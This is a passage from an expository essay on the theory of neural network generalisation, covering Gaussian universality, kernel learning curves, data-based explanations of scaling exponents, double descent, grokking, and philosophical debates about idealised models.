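where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. For inputs with mean zero, Σ is the covariance matrix, so once training has fixed w, no other property of the inputs affects the test error. Other properties can still affect w itself, which depends on the particular training sample. But when the inputs have many coordinates that depend only weakly on one another, the sample's effect on w is nearly the same as for Gaussian inputs. The reason is similar to the reason why the sum of many dice rolls follows a bell curve, although a single roll does not.

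Universality fails when the label depends on structure that covariances don't capture. Suppose each input has three coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is their product. Within each class, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. Gaussian copies of the two classes would therefore have the same distribution, and no learner could tell them apart. On the real data, a network can learn the rule perfectly, if necessary by memorising the labels of all eight possible inputs.

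Refinetti and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn distributions of increasing complexity. If so, a Gaussian stand-in may describe the start of training better than the end.

The theory of kernel regression involves two separate Gaussian assumptions. The first is that the inputs are Gaussian. The second, which underlies the formula for test error, is that the kernel's modes behave like independent Gaussian variables. The second is false even when the first is true. If z is a Gaussian input, z and z² − 1 are typical modes, but z² − 1 is not Gaussian, because it can never fall below −1, and it is not independent of z, because z determines it. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, say that the formula's conditions "emphatically do not apply" to any realistic case.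 They nevertheless cite several experimental studies in which the formula held with small error, even with modest numbers of examples. One of these is *More Than a Toy* (2022) by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, on how representations from real networks generalise.

### Predicting test error from image statistics

The formula requires the kernel's modes and eigenvalues. Researchers usually find these by building a large matrix from the data and diagonalising it numerically. Karkada and colleagues instead wrote them down directly, treating the images as if they were Gaussian.

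First they rotate the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Let γᵢ be the variance of coordinate i, and let zᵢ be that coordinate rescaled to variance 1. The modes are products of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ, a standard family that begins 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2. A mode's eigenvalue is the product of one factor of γᵢ for each power of zᵢ in its leading term and a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the mode's total degree. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, this coefficient is proportional to 1/σ² for degree 1 and 1/σ⁴ for degree 2.

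Suppose that σ² = 10 and that two of the coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.05. Apart from a common factor, the eigenvalues are:

| Mode | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ | 1/10 | 0.1 |
| z₁² − 1 | 1²/100 | 0.01 |
| z₂ | 0.05/10 | 0.005 |
| z₁z₂ | (1 × 0.05)/100 | 0.0005 |

As the training set grows, the kernel learns these modes from top to bottom. It learns a curved pattern along a strong direction before a straight-line pattern along a weak one.

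The formula also needs the target's coefficient on each mode. Karkada and colleagues estimated these from labelled images, typically using 80,000 images and 30,000 polynomials. Real images are not quite Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and a simple estimate counts some of the target's variance more than once. To correct for this, they removed each polynomial's overlap with the earlier ones. Without this correction, the predictions for real targets were often far off.

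With the correction, they predicted how test error falls with the number of examples for several kernels on three image collections: CIFAR-5m, house numbers from Google Street View, and a low-resolution ImageNet. The real tasks included telling vehicles from animals and even digits from odd ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they also predicted how many images the kernel needs to reduce the squared error to half the target's variance, including the constant factors that most theories leave out.

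The success has conditions. The images in CIFAR-5m are artificial, so they are only a close approximation of natural data. For some kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the variance must also be spread over enough directions. The effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², measures this spread. It was only about 9 for unprocessed CIFAR-5m, although each image has 3,072 numbers. For one such kernel, the researchers generally needed at least 20. When they checked the modes directly, they reached 21 on the house numbers and 40 on ImageNet by partly evening out the variances and rescaling every image to the same length. This preprocessing moved the data towards the idealisation before the test.

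The predictions were less accurate on simpler data, such as MNIST's handwritten digits and a table of mushroom characteristics, because these datasets are too far from Gaussian. A coordinate of a complicated photograph mixes many influences and so tends to follow a bell curve, while a column in a table may take only two or three values. A Gaussian assumption that works for photographs may therefore fail on simpler data.

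The results above assume a frozen kernel. To test whether the same statistics matter when features change, Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the rich regime, each on a single polynomial target, and recorded the time until the error fell to 0.1. Polynomials with smaller eigenvalues took longer to learn, as the theory predicts, but the time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, rather than as 1/λ, as it would under a frozen kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, not 100. The covariance of the images thus helps to predict which polynomials a feature-learning network learns slowly, but the kernel formula overestimates how much the learning time grows as the eigenvalue shrinks.

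### Models that put structure back

Gaussian data contain no objects, grammar or distinct skills. Some theorists have built artificial data that contain one such kind of structure and are still simple enough to analyse.

One approach assumes that natural data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Photographs of a single face, for instance, may vary mainly with pose and lighting, although each has thousands of pixels. With n examples spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the target is smooth, a learner that copies the neighbour's answer makes an error proportional to this distance, so its squared error falls as n^(−2/d). A learner that interpolates linearly between neighbours does better, at n^(−4/d). To halve its squared error, the first learner would need 2^1,536 times as much data in 3,072 dimensions, but only about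 1,000 times as much in 20. This explains how learning can be feasible, but it uses only smoothness and ignores any other structure the data might have.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a task such as predicting text consists of many discrete skills, or "quanta", which differ greatly in how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+q)) and a network has learned the first K skills, its remaining loss comes from the rarer skills and is proportional to K^(−q). If the network's size is the bottleneck and each skill takes up a fixed amount of room, K is proportional to the number of weights, and the loss falls as that number to the power −q. If data are the bottleneck and each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, K grows only as n^(1/(1+q)), where n is the number of training examples, so the loss falls as n^(−q/(1+q)).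 For q = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for size and 0.33 for data. Because the argument predicts a relation between two measurable exponents, it is easier to refute than a theory that predicts only a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have since proved versions of the argument for several artificial tasks, including one made up of many parity problems. Those proofs do not show whether natural text divides into skills of this kind.

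Random grammars add hierarchy. A symbol at the top, which might represent the subject of a text, expands into a pair of symbols, each of which expands into another pair, and so on down to the words. Suppose there are ten symbols at every level and each can expand into either of two pairs. With six levels, the grammar has 120 rules and produces sentences of 64 words. Each sentence takes 63 expansions, so each top symbol can produce 2⁶³ sentences, or about 9 billion billion, provided that no two symbols share a pair. A learner can't see enough of these sentences to succeed by comparing them whole, but it has only 120 rules to discover.

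Words that the same rule produces tend to occur together, which helps the learner infer the rules. Cagnetta and colleagues report from earlier work on such grammars that correlations between short strings and later words can be enough to recover the whole hierarchy, and that more data let a network use longer contexts. Kernel methods and shallow networks fail to learn even simple grammars of this type. Gaussian inputs would have hidden this difference between them and deep networks, because such inputs have no hierarchy for a deep network to exploit.

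### Scaling exponents as a test

All of these models can produce a power law relating loss to data, so Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponent as the decisive test of a theory.

Kernel regression gives the simplest derivation. Suppose that the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−(1+a)) and that the target's variance in mode i is vᵢ² = i^(−(1+b)), with a and b both positive. With n examples and no noise or ridge, the kernel has n units of learnability, which go mostly to the first n modes or so because the eigenvalues fall off steadily. The part of the target that the kernel misses is roughly

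Σ i^(−(1+b)), summed over i > n, ≈ n^(−b)/b.

The overfitting factor settles to a constant, so the test error falls as n^(−b) if b is less than 2(1 + a). Otherwise, the small remaining errors in the learned modes dominate. With b = 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

The derivation explains why the loss follows a power law if the target does, but not why the target does, and b must still be measured. The other models have the same limitations. An exponent of 0.1 for data fits a kernel with b = 0.1, a surface with d = 20 or 40 dimensions, and a set of skills with q = 0.11. Testing any of these explanations requires measuring b, d or q independently of the learning curve that the explanation is supposed to predict.

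The loss may follow a power law without a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained models on artificial data such as random walks on graphs. Cagnetta and colleagues report that the loss in this work followed a power law although the data had no explicit power-law structure. Theories that start from a power law in the data can therefore be at best one of several explanations.

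### Predicting an exponent for language

Cagnetta and colleagues have gone furthest with real text. They consider the case in which the amount of training text, rather than model size or computation, limits performance. Their argument uses two measurable properties of a text.

The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They count how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than it would by chance, and take the strongest pattern in the resulting table. Its strength falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about 1/√P, and any correlation weaker than that disappears in the noise. The greatest distance at which a network can detect a correlation is therefore

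n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees the previous n tokens, and H∞ its limit for very long contexts. They assume that Hₙ − H∞ falls as n^(−γ). If a network trained on P tokens makes nearly perfect use of the last n* tokens and no use of earlier ones, its loss exceeds H∞ by an amount proportional to

(n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β)).

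The predicted exponent is thus γ/(2β). They tested it on TinyStories, a collection of children's-style short stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by training GPT-2-style networks from scratch on different amounts of text:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
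| Measured, all points fitted (12 and 8) | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The predicted ranges are plus or minus one standard error, and the measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. On TinyStories, the predicted and measured exponents agree well at first, but the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger training sets, until the two ranges barely overlap. According to the theory, the agreement should break down once n* approaches the longest context the network can process.

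A second test used the loss at each context length n separately. The theory implies that these loss curves differ only in scale, so multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing P by n^(2β) should make them coincide. The curves for the GPT-2-style networks did coincide. For a LLaMA-style network on TinyStories, they lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Using 0.65 would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, yet the network's overall loss remained compatible with the original prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

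They describe the result as a prediction from first principles without free parameters. The exponent does follow from the premises, but several of the premises come from measurement. Nobody can calculate γ by counting, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 550 billion contexts of only three tokens. They therefore estimated γ from the losses of networks trained on the largest training set. Networks of different designs gave consistent values, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text, but the prediction still depends on trained networks as well as the text. On WikiText, the central estimate uses only three context lengths.

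The fits also use straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor from the loss. Assuming a different floor could change both the predicted and the measured exponents, though they might still agree with each other.

The theory assumes that the network learns to use the tokens within its reach faster than its reach grows. The overall exponent is the smaller of γ/(2β) and δ, the exponent at which the loss falls within a fixed context. On TinyStories, the measured δ was larger than γ/(2β) for contexts of up to 12 tokens, as the theory requires.

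Cagnetta and colleagues' largest networks had 600 million weights, and n* reached only a few tens of tokens, the length of a few sentences. Commercial language models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so only one of the two datasets is human writing. The theory does not cover how loss depends on model size. Even so, it predicts a number for ordinary transformers on real text that the experiments could have contradicted.

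### Is a theory of data what is missing?

Some people conclude that theorists have been studying networks when they should have been studying data. In a comment under *Quick Paper Review*, a review of Simon and colleagues' paper, one reader argues that the theory of networks is already quite sophisticated but still explains little about leading language models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a language model can generalise to a new task only if that task has something in common with its training text. The commenter admits that current theories of data can't explain much about what the two have in common. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could work this out in advance from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

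The reviewer replies that the theorem supports the opposite point equally well. A rock does not generalise from any amount of data, so the learner's inductive bias must matter too. The 2016 experiment with random labels had already shown that an explanation must refer to what the network has to learn. The reviewer also sees no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice than the theory of networks has been. Simon and colleagues want both theories and consider them parts of the same project.

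The results on kernels and language support the view that the data and the learner both matter, and they give some idea of how. In kernel regression, each eigenvalue is a product of variances, which come from the data, and a coefficient, which comes from the kernel. In the theory of language, the exponent is the smaller of two numbers, one that depends on the text and one that depends on the learner. If the learner is good enough, the exponent depends only on the text, which would explain why replacing a GPT-2-style network with a LLaMA-style one hardly affected it. Simon and colleagues mention a similar finding for images, where convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well given the same computation, data and training recipe.

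This is the best evidence for concentrating on data, but it applies only to learners that are already good. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to have much worse exponents on the same text. They also cite a case where the choice between two deep architectures matters. On artificial grammars, convolutional networks can learn from less data than their theory allows, because these networks treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. A theory based only on the text would predict the same exponent for all of these learners and would probably be wrong for some.

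## Double descent and grokking as tests of rival explanations

Double descent and grokking surprised the people who first measured them, and theorists have since used both to test explanations of generalisation. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as a network gets larger, trains for longer or has more data. In grokking, a network fits its training set early but starts to do well on new data only much later. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that engineers rarely meet either effect and that many of the published explanations are too narrow to be much use.

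### Measuring double descent

Statistics textbooks describe a trade-off in which a model with too few adjustable weights can't fit the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the noise, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve as the number of weights grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended this curve past the point where the model fits its training set exactly. They trained only the output weights of a network on 10,000 MNIST digits, leaving the first layer at its random starting weights. Test error followed the U up to a peak at 10,000 first-layer features, where the network could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. They found similarly shaped curves for a two-layer network with all its weights trained and for random forests,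 which average many decision trees.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in standard architectures. When they trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training set. The test error of a large network also fell, rose and fell again within a single training run. In some translation experiments, transformers trained on 18,000 examples did worse than same-sized ones trained on 4,000.

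Nakkiran and colleagues proposed to describe all three cases with one quantity, the effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. According to their hypothesis, test error behaves oddly when this number is close to the number of examples in the training set. Unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, the effective model complexity depends on the labels and the training time, so it can account for why label noise moves the peak towards larger networks and why a peak can occur during training. But the hypothesis is informal, because they chose their cut-off for "almost zero" by rule of thumb and could not specify the width of the region where test error behaves oddly.

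### Why the peak is where the data can just be fitted

The fruit network shows why a model that can only just fit its data is fragile. Suppose that 10 apples and 10 pears cost 20 euros, and 10 apples and 11 pears cost 21. These two baskets determine that each fruit costs 1 euro. If somebody mistakenly records the second basket as 22 euros, the only weights that fit are 0 for an apple and 2 for a pear. The baskets differ by one pear, so the pear's weight rises by the whole error.

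If the training set contains only the second basket, many pairs of weights fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-norm solution), and the same mistake then moves each price by about 5 cents. With hundreds of varied baskets, no weights fit them all, and the mistakes largely average out.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the effect exactly for linear regression. Each example has p independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the correct weights are β, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². With n training examples, the minimum-norm solution has an average squared error, measured against noise-free answers, of

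(1 − n/p)‖β‖² + σ² n/(p − n − 1) if n ≤ p − 2,

σ² p/(n − p − 1) if n ≥ p + 2,

and the error is infinite in between. The term with ‖β‖² is the part of the signal that the model misses, because n examples reveal only n of the p directions in which β can point.

The noise term follows from a geometrical argument. To fit the noise in one example without changing the fit to the others, the weights have to move along the part of that example's input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. With 100-dimensional inputs, the squared length of that part averages 51 if there are 50 examples, but only 6 if there are 95, because the other examples cover most directions. The shorter this part is, the further the weights have to move to change the output by a given amount. The squared movement averages σ²/(p − n − 1) per example, and adding this up over the n examples gives the noise term.

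For 100 inputs, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Missed signal | Noise contribution | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1σ² | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.0σ² | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 4.2σ² | 0.37 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 24σ² | 1.00 |
| 105 | 0 | 25σ² | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0σ² | 0.04 |

Always answering zero would also score 1.00, so training on 95 examples gives the model no advantage. The general formula for kernel regression, applied to 100 equal eigenvalues, gives the same noise contribution of 1.0σ² at 50 examples but only 19σ² at 95. The formula is an approximation for large systems and is least accurate near the peak.

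If a model uses only some of the inputs that matter, the omitted ones act as noise, so test error peaks even when every label is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks when the network's form does not match the task. They found a peak on CIFAR-100 without adding label noise, and *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports the same for convolutional networks.

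The second descent also does not mean that more weights are always better. In the linear model, the largest model can be the best when inputs are added in random order. But if the theorist knows which inputs matter most and adds those first, the best model has no more weights than there are examples.

### What regularisation removes

A ridge penalty on large weights can flatten the double descent peak. The peak comes from directions along which the training inputs vary only weakly, because fitting amplifies noise there. If the inputs vary with strength s along a direction, fitting without a penalty multiplies the noise along it by 1/s. A ridge of strength δ changes this factor to s/(s² + δ). With δ = 1, the factor for a weak direction with s = 0.1 drops from 10 to 0.099, while the factor for a strong direction with s = 10 barely changes, from 0.100 to 0.099.

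Belkin and colleagues noted in 2019 that, according to work by Hastie and colleagues, a ridge penalty of the best strength removes double descent from linear regression. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for networks with a random first layer. In the experiments of *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), even a small ridge penalty removed the peak in test error on both artificial and real data. The peak's position also depends on the assumptions. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes linear models in which the peak occurs with fewer weights than examples.

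### From linear regression to deep networks

Nakkiran and colleagues call the mechanism in deep networks an important open question, but they expect it to resemble the one in linear models. Their experiments give this some support. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped a good deal near the peak, as one would expect if noise strongly distorted each network's outputs differently.

A more direct test is to remove the weak directions from the data. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) describes this experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. When the researchers kept only the 100 or fewer directions along which the images vary most, the test error no longer rose and fell a second time during training. This is good evidence because the idea for the intervention came from a linear model, and the deep network responded as that model predicts.

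However, nobody can apply the formula to a ResNet, because it requires the number and strength of the features, and a deep network's features change during training. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) traces the peak in linear regression to the weakest direction of the features, but warns that its link to model size may not hold for neural networks. For deep networks, then, the linear account predicts the shape of the curve and the effect of some interventions, but researchers still have to measure where the peak occurs.

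### Delayed generalisation

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. With p numbers there are p² pairs to add, and a network trained on some of them has to predict the answers for the rest. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 6 comes between 5 and 7.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on addition, division and similar operations. In their most striking run, they trained on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to reach near-perfect accuracy on the unseen half divided by the time to reach it on the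 training half, which here is about 1,000.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation on permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% made generalisation take 40–50% longer. The delay mostly disappears with large training sets, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same for addition modulo 97. Power and colleagues also found that training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, needed less than half as much data as training with most of the other changes they tried.

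Weight decay can itself produce a delay, as the fruit network shows. Take the original basket of one apple and one pear for 2 euros, start the weights at (3, 0), and let them follow

dw/dt = −∇L − 0.01w.

The weights quickly reach (2.5, −0.5), which fits the training data but has a test error of 9. The decay then slowly shrinks the difference between the weights, moving them along the line of fitting solutions towards (1, 1). Training error falls below 0.01 at a time of about 0.6, and test error at about 330. Halving the decay roughly doubles the delay before test error falls. If the fruit cost 1.80 and 0.20 instead, the weights would pass close to the correct prices and then move away from them.

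*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law of this type for real networks. Under this law, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norm (overall size) of the weights when the network has memorised its training set and their norm after it generalises. In 20 runs on modular multiplication, the norm shrank almost exactly exponentially, as in the fruit network. On a parity task, the network never memorised first and there was no delay, which also fits the law.

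The delay was about 3,320 steps for multiplication modulo 97 and 960 for addition. The paper attributes the longer delay to the larger norm of the memorising weights. Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplication modulo 97, without zero, is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The task itself is therefore unlikely to explain a delay 3.5 times as long, and the difference in norms needs its own explanation.

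### The circuit inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon fitted the training set but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through it.

The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. It then combines the angles of a and b with the school formula

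cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. One frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and if they had equal weight, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, against 5.

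Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. They then tracked the circuit during training by measuring the loss with only these five frequencies left in and, separately, with only these taken out. Both measures improved smoothly before test accuracy jumped.

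From this they divided training into three phases, in which the network memorises the training set, then the addition circuit forms, and then weight decay removes the memorised part. The jump comes in the last phase, after the circuit has formed. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution spoils the circuit's outputs until then.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extends this to fully connected ReLU networks. The researchers extracted the phases (starting angles) of the waves in the trained weights and built an idealised network from them. In one experiment, heavy label noise kept the real networks at 0.40% accuracy, but the idealised versions reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This is plausible, but the researchers knew the algorithm when they built the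 idealised network, so some of its accuracy comes from structure they supplied.

### Rival accounts of the delay

The circuit shows what the network has learned but not why gradient descent memorises first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and hypothesises that only these two kinds matter for the loss in modular addition.

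Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a shift from lazy to rich training. In their account, the network first memorises the training set, much as a kernel method with a fixed kernel would, and generalises only once its features change.

Also in 2023, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel modelled grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. According to *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026), their approach uses statistical mechanics to find competing memorised and generalising solutions in a two-layer network. A simple case of this is the Bayesian learner that switches to a different region of weights once it has seen enough examples.

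Other theorists simplify the network until they can solve it, often by making its neurons square their inputs. Squaring cos u + cos v produces the term 2 cos u cos v, which equals cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), so a single layer of such neurons can supply the cosine of a sum. In 2023, Gromov used this kind of structure to write down exact weights for modular addition, and trained networks reached similar ones. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies the course of training and gives explicit solutions for a related problem motivated by the same two-layer network. These calculations come closest to a derivation from the training equations, but they describe a network that engineers don't use.

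The accounts overlap, and several could be true at once. They differ in what ought to change the delay:

| Account | Source of the delay | Distinctive prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit formation and cleanup | Memorised parts spoil the output of a working circuit | The circuit grows smoothly before accuracy jumps |
| Shrinking norm | Weight decay takes time to reduce the weights | The delay grows with the logarithm of the norm ratio |
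| Lazy to rich | Features change only after the network has fitted the data | The delay depends on output scale and can occur without weight decay |
| Phase transition | Two solutions compete | The preferred solution changes abruptly at a threshold |

Removing weight decay gives conflicting results. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues obtained their longest delay with no weight decay. Weight decay therefore can't be the only cause of the late improvement. The two experiments differed in task, network depth and batch size, and random batches can act as a mild regulariser.

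Enlarging the starting weights can create grokking where it does not normally occur. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weak grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules in a non-standard set-up, which Jeffares and van der Schaar identify as greatly enlarged starting weights. This result fits both the norm account, since large weights take longer to shrink, and the lazy-to-rich account, since large starting weights usually make training lazier. Changing only the output multiplier is a cleaner test because it does not change the size of the starting weights.

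*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes architectural changes that give networks less freedom to memorise, for instance by keeping their internal signals bounded. In modular arithmetic, these changes greatly shortened or removed the delay before generalisation, so a long delay is not necessary for learning the rule. This result does not refute the phase-transition calculation, because a different architecture can move the threshold or make the memorised solution less favourable.

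The smooth changes that Nanda and colleagues measured are also compatible with a phase transition. A calculation that compares competing solutions can show which one a network will end up with, while the measurements follow one network as it approaches that solution. Testing the phase-transition account would require calculating the threshold for a given network and then checking it by experiment.

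### Are these effects worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one effect after the fact, from broad theories that also make predictions in other settings. As an illustration, they "explain" both double descent and grokking by the number of network weights that round to a prime. This number tracks test performance in their examples, but nobody would expect to improve a network by increasing it. They counted 389 papers at three large conferences in 2024 that mentioned double descent, grokking or a third effect of this type. They recommend that researchers keep studying such effects but use them to test general theories, since the experiments need few resources and the settings are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

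Double descent is generally rare in practice. Regularisation and early stopping usually remove it, and it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* likewise describes an effect that many networks show when trained without either precaution. Belkin and colleagues estimated in 2018 that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion weights, one for each combination of image and class. By that estimate, many ImageNet networks were too small to reach the peak. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, in which the peak survived even when they stopped each run at the best moment.

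The linear account of double descent applies broadly, even if the effect is rare. One short formula covers changes in both the number of examples and the number of weights, and the same reasoning explains peaks that occur without label noise and the effect of a ridge penalty. The account also corrected the general belief that a model which fits its training data exactly must generalise badly.

The criticism has more force against work on grokking. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed, and the circuit of sines and cosines is specific to modular arithmetic. But Nanda and colleagues' explanation differs importantly from the prime-number one because they removed the parts it names and the network failed as predicted. They also found, more broadly, that steady progress inside a network can precede a sudden jump in accuracy,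 and researchers can look for this pattern in other networks.

Grokking is still a weak test of the larger theories in this dispute. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this for the sake of a simple theory of realistic networks. A transformer that learns a table of 12,769 sums is both small and handcrafted. If their theory failed to predict its behaviour, they could reasonably say the case lies outside the theory's range, so a correct prediction would not be strong evidence for the theory either.

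## When a simplified model explains, and how to judge a theory

It is reasonable to excuse a theory from small, handcrafted cases only if people agree on what it has to achieve elsewhere. Researchers do not. Some are satisfied with a formula that matches measurements, while others want a proof, or a rule that engineers can use. Philosophers of science have long argued over a related question, mostly with gases, fluids and magnets as examples: can a model that is false of a system explain what the system does? Here the model is a simplified network and the system is a real one. (Whether a trained network can itself explain the weather or the proteins it makes predictions about is a separate debate.)

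### Deduction from true premises

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. The deduction must be valid and the premises true. The fruit network example meets both conditions. The law is the rule for gradient descent, and the circumstances are the single basket and the start at (0, 0). It follows that the weights approach (1, 1). If we add the true prices as a premise, the correct price of the test basket follows too.

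A valid deduction can fail to explain its conclusion because it infers a cause from its effect. If a network's sharpness hovers at 200, and we know that sharpness settles at 2/η, we can deduce that the learning rate η is 0.01. But the learning rate is 0.01 because an engineer chose it, not because of the sharpness.

A full simulation also meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, because the computer derives the trained weights from the actual rule, data and starting point. The physicist Michael Fisher thought this kind of derivation worthless as an explanation of matter. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) quotes him imagining a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation for a complicated material. Even if the right answer came out, Fisher says, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". We can already run the full computation for neural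 networks, yet why they generalise is still a puzzle. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about maps, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. The philosophers disagree about what an explanation may leave out.

### Corrections that are still owed

Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists may simplify a problem to make it solvable, as Galileo did, if they can put the missing detail back. A physicist who ignores friction in a pendulum can add a term for it later. McMullin took it as evidence that a model is roughly true when such corrections follow naturally from it and improve its predictions.

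In the small linear network, the frozen kernel passes this test under the usual scaling, where the first correction is almost exact. That correction comes from the training equations, whereas van der Waals's constants had to come from measurements. The kernel fails the test when the output multiplier is small enough, because each further correction then makes the answer worse.

*Deidealization: No Easy Reversals* describes an influential defence of idealisations, that scientists can correct them later, and questions how easily scientists can do so. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think that philosophers have set the standard for correction too high, and that scientists can check a model against more realistic ones without reversing every simplification. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, goes further and argues that idealisations can help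 to explain even if they are neither correctable nor harmless.

Some scientists never intend to correct their models. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg defined idealisation as intentionally introducing distortion and distinguished three practices. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify to get a solution and plan to restore the detail later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that produce the effect. In multiple-models idealisation, they use several models that contradict one another, each for its own purpose. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue that each practice has its own justification. If so, failing to restore the detail is a defect in a Galilean model, but not necessarily in the other kinds.

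At present, theorists use the solvable networks as multiple models. They use the deep linear network to study the order of learning and the frozen kernel to calculate test error, without choosing between them. Simon and colleagues want a single theory, and they accept interim assumptions only if someone eventually explains them. By their standard, the solvable networks are Galilean idealisations that theorists have yet to correct.

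### Details that make no difference

Michael Strevens argued in 2008 that a good explanatory model is false only about things that make no difference to the effect. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as having no size, which is harmless because the size of real molecules hardly matters at low density. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes his term for these distorted factors, "explanatory irrelevancies".

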